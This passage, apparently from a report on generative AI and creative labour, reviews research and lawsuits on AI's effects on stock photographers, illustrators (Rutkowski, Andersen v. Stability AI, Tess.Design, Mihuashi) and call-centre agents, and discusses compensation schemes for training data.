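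Some artists reacted before AI images were common. In the first six months after the announcement, new images fell by 11 percent, almost entirely because people uploaded fewer non-AI images. Goldberg and Lam searched contributors' forums from that time and found no one who said they were leaving, although one contributor asked how photographers could compete with someone who generates a hundred images without effort.

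Those artists may have been reacting to the policy itself. Huang, Fu and Ghose's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. So artists who withdrew from the stock platform may have moved to a site whose rules they preferred.

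### Large subjects and niches

According to the 2025 version, niche markets are particularly at risk because AI images grew fastest there. In markets with fewer than 374 images before the change, new images rose by about 160 percent, compared with 85 percent in larger ones.

Yet established artists lost more in the larger markets, where sales of non-AI images fell by 38 percent, compared with 23 percent in the small ones. The warning makes sense if the concern is AI's share of new pictures, but a photographer choosing what to shoot would care more about sales. The 2026 version finds that artists who don't use AI have moved towards niches, as the difference in sales would encourage them to do.

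### Model releases

A *model release* is a document in which the person in a picture permits its commercial use. The platform requires one for images containing a person's likeness, but not for pictures of food or landscapes. Goldberg and Lam therefore compared markets made up mostly of pictures of people with the other ordinary markets.

In the markets for images of people, the number of artists uploading non-AI images fell by 20 percent, compared with 24 percent in other markets, and their uploads fell by 17 percent, compared with 23 percent. The researchers suggest that model releases helped these artists stand out. An AI-generated face may resemble a real person who has not signed a release, whereas a photographer can show the model's signature, so an advertiser who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to prefer the photograph.

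But AI sellers did not avoid pictures of people. Total uploads rose by 145 percent in those markets and by 87 percent in the others, which suggests that releases were not much of a barrier to AI sellers. The researchers' explanation could still be right, because photographs of people usually cost more to make, so AI saves more money on them.

If the platform is Adobe Stock, its own rules weaken the explanation further. *Two updates for submitting generative AI content* (Hayward, 2023) announced on 21 July 2023 that sellers of AI images showing fictional people no longer had to attach a release and only had to tick a box stating that the people were fictional. Adobe also began to accept photo-realistic AI images as photos. These changes came at about the start of the study's main period, seven months after the first announcement. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* still require a release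 if an AI image portrays an identifiable person. A photographer therefore needs a signed release to sell an ordinary portrait, while a competitor can sell a similar AI image of a fictional person without one.

The artists who stayed in the markets for images of people didn't sell more either. Sales of non-AI images fell by about 32 percent there and 31 percent elsewhere. The chance that a new non-AI image would sell fell by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the other markets. Releases may have helped artists stay in the market but did not protect their sales.

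The slower departure of these artists could have other causes. Portrait photographers may have kept uploading through a bad year because they had already paid for studios and had regular models. Buyers may have wanted real faces because early image generators made obvious mistakes with hands and eyes. Total sales also rose faster in markets for images of people, by 59 percent compared with 33 percent in the other markets, which may have encouraged photographers to wait. The two sets of markets differed in more than releases, so the study can't separate these causes.

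Labels could also help human-made work stand out. *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) argues that credible proof of origin becomes economically important if audiences value human-made work. The stock platform labelled AI images in every market that admitted them, so the study has no unlabelled markets to compare. Its results are consistent with labels helping, but they don't test whether labels help.

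### Dividing the larger sales

Suppose 100 artists together used to sell 100 images a month in one market, at a net price of $3 each. The artists received about $100 in total and the platform kept $200. Under the 2026 estimates, sales rise to 182 images, 72 of them non-AI and 110 AI.

Artists who sell non-AI images now receive $72 together. The number of people uploading such images falls from 100 to 71, so each still earns about $1 on average. But uploads of non-AI images fall by only 15 percent, so uploads per artist rise by about 20 percent for the same income. Some of that rise may be because the people who left had uploaded the least, not because those who stayed uploaded more.

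The remaining sales also went to fewer sellers. The 2025 version measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. The index for non-AI images rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400, roughly equivalent to going from seven sellers of equal size to five. The researchers infer that some of the artists who left had made a substantial share of the sales.

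Sellers of AI images receive $110. There are now 147 active artists, so at least 76 of them upload AI images, earning at most $1.45 each on average. Up to 29 of these could be established artists who switched to AI, because the study counts an artist who switches as one fewer uploading non-AI images. The 29 percent decline therefore doesn't mean 29 percent of the artists lost their livelihoods. These figures are rough because they combine separate averages from many markets.

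On these figures the platform's share rises from $200 to $364, but that assumes every extra sale brings in extra money, which may not be true under a subscription. If a subscriber pays $30 for ten images and uses six, the artists receive $6 and the platform keeps $24. If AI images help her find nine she can use, the artists receive $9 and the platform keeps $21. The platform gains only if the better choice of images brings in new subscribers, sells larger plans or persuades existing customers to stay. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the platform probably did gain, but they had no data on its revenue.

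The platform also had to check many more images, and photographers who had never used AI had to wait in the same queue as those who had. The photographer Robert Kneschke said that waiting times at Adobe Stock sometimes exceeded two months and that long-standing photographers faced mass rejections (PetaPixel, *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*, 2025). In mid-May 2025 Adobe limited uploads based on factors including past acceptance rates and sales.

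A platform can also change who gets sales by changing its search page. In January 2025 Adobe Stock began hiding AI images unless the customer chose to see them, then reversed the change within days. In the forum thread *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* (2025), sellers of AI images complained that nobody had warned them, and an Adobe employee described the change as a test on some customers. These sellers had no control over the search page, just as photographers had none over the decision to admit AI images.

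Buyers appear to have gained, since they bought more images at unchanged prices. How much they gained depends on how much the new images differ from one another. In 2025 the researchers found that AI images tended to differ from earlier pictures in their markets and increased variety. The 2026 version finds that most AI images fall into a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value. It still finds a 10 percent rise in quality, or 2 percent among non-AI images.

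The quality measure doesn't separate how good an image is from how popular its subject is. In the 2025 version, it was the chance that an image would sell, as predicted by a model trained on sales before AI arrived. A "low-quality" artist is therefore one whose pictures resemble those that seldom sold, which could be a careless photographer or a careful one who covers an unpopular subject. Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that Goldberg himself was unsure whether it is bad for less competitive sellers to leave.

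### Evidence from other marketplaces

Artists on the stock platform uploaded less when AI images competed with theirs, and Unsplash's photographers uploaded less after the site released their pictures for AI training. A platform that both admitted AI images and released its contributors' pictures for training could lose more new photographs than either study suggests.

Books show a similar pattern. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2026) used detection software on 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Between 2023 and mid-2026, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per book fell by about 54 percent. Books without AI text lost the most ground in genres where AI had spread furthest. This is weaker causal evidence than the stock-image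 study, because writers may have brought AI into the genres that were already changing fastest.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports that on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga-style art, illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted less after a prominent image generator launched. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next. Stock photographers lack this protection because stock buyers usually need one picture at a time.

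### Incomes outside the platform

The stock-image study covers what people did on one platform, so its data would look the same whether an artist who stopped uploading had moved to another agency, taken a salaried job or given up photography. Leaving might have been a sensible use of time for someone who earned $20 a month from stock pictures, but a full-time contributor could have lost most of their income.

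The study also does not record how long anyone worked. Suppose a photographer used to spend 20 hours a month making pictures that earned $200, and now uses AI to earn $150 in five hours. Her sales have fallen by a quarter, but she earns $30 an hour instead of $10. Another photographer who works 30 hours for the same $150 is much worse off, earning $5 an hour.

The study also can't show whether the artists who lost sales had made pictures used to train the image generators. Some who left may have had no work in the training data, and some who did may have kept selling. This matters for training licences because a photographer who refuses one may still lose sales to a generator trained on other people's pictures.

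### Paying the owners of training images

Goldberg and Lam think their findings may support some compensation for people whose work trains AI models, though they don't calculate how much. Their argument concerns fair use, where one of the four factors a court considers is how the copying affects the market for the original work. The fall in non-AI sales is evidence against AI companies' argument that their models' output does not replace the works they trained on. A court would still have to connect that fall to the particular works in the case.

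The researchers do not support a ban on AI images, because buyers benefit from them, but they think stronger copyright protection could slow the crowding out by making AI images more expensive to produce. They doubt charging different prices for AI and non-AI images would help photographers. A lower price for AI images would make them more attractive to buyers, and a higher one would encourage people to make more of them.

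Compensation for training would not necessarily reach the people who lost sales. Suppose two photographers each lose $300 a year to images from a generator trained on 5,000 of the first photographer's pictures and none of the second's. If the developer pays 2 cents a picture, the first receives $100 and the second receives nothing, because payment depends on the use of pictures rather than on lost sales.

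## Illustrators: imitation of style and its effect on orders and pay

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist, paints wizards, dragons and dreamlike landscapes for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download for free. By mid-September, its users had put Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 prompts, MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci had each appeared in about 2,000 prompts at most.

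Rutkowski had unintentionally made his pictures easy to learn from. He had posted many of them in high quality on ArtStation, a portfolio website, with English descriptions for people who use screen readers. The model also learned from those descriptions what each picture showed. An earlier generator had used his name as an example prompt, which probably spread it further.

Nobody asked him or paid him. At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a picture had been published, and found images labelled with his name that he hadn't made. An art director who looks him up can have the same trouble, so he may lose work even from clients who never meant to replace him. His name is still popular. He came second among illustrators when the video-editing company Kapwing counted names in prompts for Midjourney, a rival generator, according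 to Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney*. The Chinese artist WLOP came first, with 166,415 images and videos.

### Why nobody owns a style

An illustrator owns each picture but not the style. Nobody may sell copies of "Dragon Cave" without Rutkowski's permission, but any painter may put her own wizard in front of her own dragon, with the same light and brushwork. *Labor not property* (Parker and Goldenfein, 2025) gives the example of a novelist, who owns her book about a castaway but not the idea of a castaway or the adventure story as a form. The rule keeps techniques available to later artists, including Rutkowski, who works in classical painting styles that other people developed.

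The same rule applies to AI-generated pictures. An artist suing over one must show that it is substantially similar to a particular work of hers, not just to her work in general. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his art. He had not shown enough similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

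AI companies defend themselves with the rule that copyright does not protect style. EVOX Productions is suing several of them over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026 three of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). An artist who objects to imitation therefore has a better chance in court if she challenges something other than the resemblance.

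### Andersen v. Stability AI

Three artists, led by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, brought the first copyright class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. Rutkowski joined them later. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, the art website DeviantArt and Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion.

Their main claim is about copying that happened before the generator produced anything. The German nonprofit LAION compiled lists of web addresses for about five billion pictures, so a company that wanted to train on the pictures had to download them first. The artists argue that each download was an unlicensed copy, whatever the finished model produces. The companies argue that the copying was fair use.

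The artists also argue that the trained model contains copies of their work. They cite Stability AI's former chief executive, who said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" any of them. If Stability AI trained the model on about 600 million pictures, as MIT Technology Review reported, the file has room for about three bytes per picture, enough for three letters of text. It therefore can't hold every picture, although a model can memorise some, especially those that appear many times in its training data. If the model holds protected works in some form, giving it away could count as distributing them. Judge William Orrick found this theory plausible in August 2024 and left the factual questions for a later stage, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal.

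Only the claims against Midjourney deal directly with style, and they rest on trademark law. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists' names on the chat service Discord, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The company also had a public showcase of users' images that incorporated artists' names. Orrick thought a reasonable customer might believe that the artists endorsed the product, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024). He also allowed a claim for *trade dress*, the distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made something. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), he did not think gritty fantasy paintings were protected as such, but he let the artists try to prove that their own combinations of features qualify.

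A client who hires Rutkowski is buying the look of the picture itself, so the trade dress claim is open to the same objection that defeated Lehrman and Sage's trademark claim against Lovo. The endorsement claim seems stronger because it depends on names. But if the artists won only on that claim, Midjourney could remove the names and keep the model.

Rutkowski needs the trademark claims more than some of his fellow plaintiffs do because he had not registered any works with the US Copyright Office before the suit began. Six of the ten plaintiffs had, and the main training claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) covered works registered by then.

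The trial was due to start on 8 September 2026 but has been delayed. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists said they had struggled to find a machine-learning expert willing to testify, and that Stability AI had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data without a guide to its contents. On 28 September 2026 Orrick gave them more time. On 29 September 2027 he will hear arguments about whether the artists can represent a class they think numbers in the millions, and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. There is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

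### Tess.Design's royalties for style

In May 2024, while the suit was going on, Kapwing launched a website, Tess.Design, to sell artists' styles with their consent. An artist submitted 10 to 20 works in a consistent style, and Kapwing fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion on them. Subscribers could generate pictures in that style. The artist received half of the subscription revenue from the use of her model and, unlike Shutterstock's contributors, could track that use on a dashboard.

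Few artists wanted to join Tess. Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* reports that the company wrote to 325 artists, mostly illustrators who worked for magazines such as *The New Yorker*. Half did not reply, 22 percent refused, 21 percent showed interest but never committed, and 6.5 percent joined. All 11 illustration agencies it approached declined. By 2025 Tess had about 37 artists, including 15 who had come through the website, contacted Kapwing after the launch or heard about it from another artist.

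Some of those who refused thought AI exploited artists no matter how much they were paid. Others feared that their styles would seem less valuable, or that customers would use them for products they disliked, such as cigarettes. Several expected other artists to turn against them. Those who joined hoped for passive income or wanted to hand over repetitive jobs such as wedding placards and wine labels. About a quarter of them used their own models.

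Tess took in $12,172 from 142 customers in 20 months. Half of that is $6,086, or $164 for each of 37 artists, about $8 a month. Kapwing had offered its first 25 artists advances of $300 to $4,000 and paid out $18,000. No artist earned more than the advance from use of their model. Tess announced early on that it had paid artists more than $15,500 in royalties, but nearly all of that must have been advances. In practice the artists got a small buyout, and Kapwing lost about $7,000 before counting its staff's time.

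Kapwing had hoped to sell to publishers that wanted AI illustrations but feared lawsuits. One large American media company came close to signing, but its lawyers stopped the deal because the courts hadn't settled how copyright applies to AI. Tess argued that the artist owned the copyright in every picture generated in her style and could license it to the customer. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody owns a style, since a new picture of a teapot may copy nothing from her old pictures except her way of drawing. Another problem was that the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, had already learned from millions of other people's pictures, and the 37 artists could not consent on those people's behalf.

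In the bargaining formula, C was low because a customer who didn't care about the legal risk could type an illustrator's name into Midjourney. Tess was selling permission but couldn't guarantee that it was complete. That permission will be worth more if the artists win the *Andersen* case, and very little if the courts decide that training is fair use.

Kapwing closed Tess in January 2026, citing unsettled law, artists' hostility to AI and the needs of its main business. It kept one part of the product, which lets artists set up a private assistant that imitates their own style. This may save illustrators time, but it doesn't pay them royalties.

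### Commissions on Mihuashi

Generated pictures can affect illustrators' orders whether or not anyone licenses a style. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies this on Mihuashi, the leading Chinese website for commissioning art. A customer posts a request with a budget, interested artists respond, and the customer chooses one and pays when the work is finished. Artists keep 95 percent of the price after the site's fee, compared with 33 percent on the stock-image platform.

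In October 2022 hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a paid service that generated anime pictures. Anyone could then run it at home, including people in China, where foreign generators had been hard to use. The researchers compared orders for *tachie* (full-length drawings of anime characters) with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model could not make well. Their data run from January 2022 to February 2023.

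The table shows the change in completed orders for established artists, meaning those who had registered before the leak.

| Tachie compared with wallpapers | Figure read directly from the regression | Converted to a percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | −51% | −40% |
| Orders | +116% | +222% |
| Revenue | +65% | +93% |

Zhang and colleagues report that orders rose by 116 percent and revenue by 65 percent, but these figures are coefficients that were not converted to percentages, like those in the introduction to the 2025 stock-image study. If prices had fallen by 51 percent and orders had risen by 116 percent, revenue would have risen by only 6 percent. The converted figures show prices multiplied by 0.60 and orders by 3.22, which raises revenue by 93 percent.

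On either reading, established artists together sold many more pictures at much lower prices and earned more in total. They won 97 percent of all orders after the leak, but the data end about four months later, so newcomers had little time to join. Some established artists may have used the leaked model themselves, which would help explain the lower prices.

Most of the growth came from personal orders, such as a drawing of a customer's own character. Their average price fell by about 63 percent, compared with 9 percent for commercial orders. The number of commercial orders still rose by about 48 percent. The researchers think that commercial clients needed better pictures than the leaked model could make and may have worried about copyright.

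These estimates are less certain than they look. The paper reports margins of error of practically zero because it calculates them from only two categories of picture. Comparing just two markets can't show how much they would have diverged anyway.

Like the stock-image study, this one doesn't record how long anyone worked. With prices down 40 percent, an artist earns more per hour only if her time per order falls by more than that.

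### Pictures withheld from DeviantArt

DeviantArt, where artists show their work and sell commissions, launched an image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. The site included its members' pictures in the training data by default, but reversed the default two days later after protests.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed about 6,800 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured. It compared digital artists who didn't use AI with people who make things by hand, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork, and are less threatened by image generators. After DeviantArt launched its image generator, DreamUp, the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works on the site than expected from the comparison.

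The artists don't seem to have made less art. Among 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, the digital artists did not post less there. The quality of their DeviantArt uploads, which Lin judged by the likes and comments the same pictures got on Instagram, did not change either. Lin also found no sign that AI pictures had drawn viewers away from artists who didn't use AI. The 21 percent fall therefore looks like artists withholding work from the site, much like the fall in uploads to Unsplash after it released its photographers' pictures for training.

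Artists who show less of their work on DeviantArt may get fewer offers, because game and animation companies look for illustrators there. About 11 percent of the artists in the data used AI, and those who had joined before DreamUp then published 55 to 60 percent more. AI may not have caused the whole increase, since the artists who chose to use it may have been about to publish more anyway.

### Employment and earnings in the United States

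Neither website shows what an artist earns in a year. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses official US data on jobs and earnings from 2017 to 2024. It ranks artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could affect. It then tests whether the most exposed occupations did worse than the others after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

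Makridis found little evidence of lower earnings through 2023, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment grew more slowly in more exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

The result provides little information about illustrators in particular, because the ranking measures exposure to AI that writes, not AI that draws. A copywriter would rank high and an illustrator much lower, even if image generators had taken half of the illustrator's work. One of the two main data sources covers employers' payrolls, which leave out freelancers. The other, a household survey, includes them but puts full-time illustrators in the same occupation as people who earn a little from drawing.

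### What illustrators report

In 2026, 46 percent of 549 illustrators in the United Kingdom told the Association of Illustrators that they had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half said their income had fallen, according to Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. The share who had lost work was below 40 percent in 2025, according to 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) adds that the association also found that budgets had tightened and briefs had changed.

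Illustrators who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower. A single lost job also counts the same as a lost livelihood. The rise since 2025 is better evidence, unless the mix of respondents changed a lot between the two years.

Between June and September 2025, 856 illustrators in Germany answered a survey by the professional association Illustratoren Organisation, and 94 percent of them were members. The association's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025) reports that 63 percent felt the effects of AI image generators, up from 23 percent in 2023. The question doesn't separate lost jobs from other effects. Seven percent used generative AI to make images, and none made most of their finished work with it.

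In the German survey, illustrators charged an average of €46 an hour for children's books, the most common kind of work and the lowest paid. The highest rate was €173 for graphic recording, which is drawing notes of a meeting or lecture as it happens. A graphic recorder has to be present, so clients still have to pay for her time, but her rate may have been higher long before image generators existed. Among mainly self-employed illustrators, 23 percent had a net turnover of less than €12,000 in 2024.

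More than half of the German illustrators had raised their hourly rate or planned to, so clients had not simply forced prices down. In a separate survey, only 21 percent of 380 illustrators felt fairly paid (Cowan, 2026, *Illustrator pricing in 2026*). Many illustrators may have felt underpaid before AI too, so the figure can't show how much AI has added to that.

### How orders can rise while illustrators lose work

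These findings can all be true because they describe different people and different kinds of sale. In an invented example, 100 freelance illustrators each complete ten commissions a year at £200, earning £200,000 in total. Then 46 of them each lose two commissions to AI, which costs them £18,400 in total. Cheaper production also brings in 1,000 new personal orders at £60, which go to 40 other illustrators who have started to use AI.

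The group now completes 1,908 orders instead of 1,000 and earns £241,600, 21 percent more than before. The 46 illustrators who lost work each earn £400 less, while the 40 who took the new orders each earn £1,500 more. Researchers who looked only at the market's totals would report growth, and a survey would correctly find that 46 percent had lost work. A study of company payrolls would include none of these illustrators.

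Commissions also differ from ready-made pictures. Sales of non-AI images on the stock-image platform fell by roughly 30 percent, since a buyer who just needs a picture of a tennis ball can use a generated one. Mihuashi's customers wanted a particular character and asked for changes until the drawing was right. Zhang and colleagues thought these customers still needed an artist because the generators of the time couldn't reliably make small changes.

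That was in early 2023. Newer image models, such as Google's Nano Banana, can change one detail of a picture on request, which removes part of the protection. The British and German surveys are two to three years newer than the Mihuashi data and cover a period when clients had much better alternatives. The surveys are weaker evidence of cause but a better guide to illustrators' position now. The Mihuashi study remains good evidence that cheaper pictures can bring in new customers.

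### A property right in style

Illustrators and their supporters disagree about what the law should do. Some want artists to have a right to refuse or charge when someone imitates their style, comparable to an actor's right of publicity. If each of the 93,000 prompts with Rutkowski's name had cost ten cents, slightly more than DreamUp charged, and half had gone to him, as it would to an artist on Tess, he would have earned $4,650. But users who downloaded Stable Diffusion paid nobody, so he might have struggled to collect the money.

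The legal scholars Parker and Goldenfein make the most serious objection, though they argue mainly from music. They think a right over style would turn shared elements of a culture into private property. A genre develops over generations, so the owner of a right in it would charge for other people's work. Human artists would face the same claims as AI companies, and Rutkowski might need permission from someone who painted misty castles before him.

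A narrower right would avoid much of this. Kapwing's *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images* quotes the academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who distinguish general styles from the few that become almost synonymous with one person. Legislators could go further and protect only the name, barring companies from selling images made with a living artist's name in the prompt. A court can check for a name in a prompt much more easily than it can judge a resemblance. But users could still describe the style in other words, and the rule would not help the children's book illustrator whose name nobody uses in prompts.

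Powerful clients could also take the right. In the German survey, 31 percent of illustrators said clients often or very often asked for buyouts without extra pay. A publisher that can demand a picture for all uses could add the style to the same clause, and the illustrator might then need the publisher's permission to draw in her own style for anyone else. Parker and Goldenfein expect this in music, where three companies control about 70 percent of the market. As with a voice, a ban on selling the right would help only partly, because a client could still insist on a long licence.

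### Compulsory payment for training

A government could make AI companies pay for every picture they train on instead of giving artists a veto. Nobody would have to prove that an output resembled a particular artist's work, and illustrators who refuse to deal with AI companies would still receive money.

Some copyright owners would rather negotiate than accept a fixed rate. In a brief supporting a suit against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist. A fixed rate could pay the owner of a large catalogue, such as Shutterstock, less than it can get by bargaining. An illustrator with a few hundred pictures gives up much less by accepting a fixed rate, because no AI company needs her pictures in particular.

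Dividing the money is the harder problem. If companies paid $10 million for the five billion pictures on LAION's lists, each picture would earn a fifth of a cent, and an illustrator with 1,000 pictures would receive $2. If they divided it by how often artists' names appeared in prompts, Rutkowski would get about $93,000, since his name appeared in just under 1 percent of the more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts in the 2022 count. The thousands of artists whose pictures helped the model learn to draw hands and trees, but whose names nobody used, would get nothing. Parker and Goldenfein raise the same problem in music, where payment by volume would reward prolific imitators over the few bands they copied.

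Supporters can answer that the pool could be much larger. At $1 billion, the illustrator with 1,000 pictures would receive $200, which is still less than one commission in the example. In Luo and colleagues' model, paying creators for data can even make a platform less eager to sell their new work. A collecting society could instead share the money equally or spend it on new commissions. The payment would then no longer depend on whose pictures the companies had used, which would make it close to a wage.

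### An artist's wage

Parker and Goldenfein propose a wage for artists that AI companies would partly fund. They argue that property rights leave artists to negotiate in a market where they have little bargaining power, while labour law can set a minimum that doesn't depend on it. A public body would set the payments and publish how it calculated them, and the money would not pass through publishers or record labels. France and Ireland already pay special benefits to artists, and Norway has grants and salaries for them. The American digital-rights group EFF compares artists' loss of work to AI with older disputes about automation.

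Most illustrators have no employer, so labour law is hard to apply to them. Three quarters of the German respondents were mainly self-employed. Hollywood's actors won minimum pay for their replicas because they had a union and a group of studios to bargain with, but an illustrator may have thirty small clients in a year. A state can pay artists a wage even if they have no employer, as the existing schemes show, but someone then has to decide who is an artist. A fund of €100 million a year could pay €12,000 each to about 8,300 people, while DeviantArt alone had more than 75 million registered members in 2023.

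A test based on past income from art would be workable, but it would exclude beginners, who may lose the small first jobs that used to train them. Governments that already support artists have had to decide who qualifies, so the difficulty of deciding is not a reason to reject a wage. Getting political support is a bigger obstacle, and Parker and Goldenfein admit that a wage may feel "a long way off".

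A wage also wouldn't let an artist refuse anything. Rutkowski could receive it every month and still find dragon pictures made by other people under his name. A separate rule against selling images made with a living artist's name would deal with that without making anyone the owner of a style.

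## Call-centre agents and hired experts: skill copied into models

Of the four attributes, skill gives workers the weakest claim to payment. Unlike an illustrator, who owns her pictures, a call-centre agent doesn't own the chats in which she calms angry customers and diagnoses their software problems, so her employer can usually train a model on them without a licence from her. The people who do get paid for having their skill copied are mostly professionals whom AI companies hire by the hour to teach models.

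### A tool trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company and its subcontractors. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes.

An outside AI firm used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to build a support tool for the call-centre agents. The firm fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy. During each chat, the tool suggests replies and links to technical documents. Agents can send, edit or ignore these, and on average they followed 38 percent of suggestions.

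The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers had to teach everyone, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, with agents who didn't have the tool yet as the comparison group. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but comparing only those figures would overstate the tool's effect, because the first group already resolved 2.0 before getting it. After accounting for such differences, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.3 chats an hour, or 15 percent.

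The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more chats an hour. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and they solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 chats an hour within two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

### How the tool passes on a method

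Good agents ask more questions before they propose a solution. A manager who reviews a few chats a week may only tell a new agent to work faster, but the tool can suggest the right question during a chat. The agent sees how the customer responds and can use the question again without help.

When the AI tool stopped working, agents who had used it for a few months and had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The chats of the least and most skilled agents also became more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the less skilled agents changed how they wrote.

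The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the top agents. GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of other people's text, and the links to technical documents would have helped a new agent even if no colleague had written a good reply. The researchers had no comparison version of the tool trained without the top agents' chats.

An experiment in Alibaba's customer service, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents. Both results suggest that the most skilled workers, who have the most for a model to copy, gain the least from using that model.

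### What the best agents could ask for

Suppose the average agent resolves 2 chats an hour and the best resolves 3, which is 50 percent more. If the tool raises the average to 2.3 and the best agent still resolves 3, her lead shrinks to about 30 percent, so an employer has less reason to pay extra to keep her.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay, and thought the tool had probably raised some agents' bonuses. They also warned that companies commonly raise their targets when too many agents meet them. For example, an agent might earn $700 a month plus a $300 bonus for resolving 2.2 chats an hour. If the tool raises her average from 2.0 to 2.3, she starts earning the bonus. If the company then raises the target to 2.5, she is back to $700 while resolving 15 percent more chats than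 she did without the tool.

The researchers point out that top agents now produce training data as well as help for customers, and that incentives for contributing to the model could become important, but they don't propose a rate. They roughly calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours. At that rate, a company that spends $20 million a year on 1,000 agents would save $2.4 million, before the cost of the software. If it shared a tenth of the saving among its 200 best agents, each would get $1,200 a year.

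No single agent could bargain for that money. If one of the 200 withheld her chats, a model could still learn nearly the same things from the other 199. This is the data externality again, and it makes C in the bargaining formula close to zero. She also can't withhold her chats unless she stops working.

The software company could easily have found out whom to pay. The AI firm gave top performers' chats more weight, so it had to know who they were, and it could have counted the chats it used, much as Shutterstock counts photographers' pictures. But Shutterstock needs a licence from its photographers, while the software company already had its agents' chats.

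An employer may still have a selfish reason to pay. Top agents followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If they stop devising their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. The study found no sign of this during the period it covered.

### Experts who write the test

A call-centre tool can learn from results because the company records whether the agent solved the problem. A computer can also check whether code runs. It is much harder to check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies hire professionals to define good work.

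ifeng.com's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how this works at Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies such professionals. A contributor writes a request that a user might make, an ideal answer, and a long list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One task takes several hours, and other workers then review it. For a company valuation, the criteria might give three points for counting the shares correctly and one for stating the tax rate, and take off five if the balance sheet doesn't balance. The AI company can then let its model attempt the valuation thousands of times, score every attempt and reinforce the best ones.

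The expert is paid for the hours spent writing the criteria, however often the company uses them. At $45 an hour, five hours of work pays $225. If the company scores 100,000 attempts against those criteria, the expert has earned less than a quarter of a cent per attempt.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. About 30,000 professionals now work through it each week, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. A month later, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) found platforms such as Mercor recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more.

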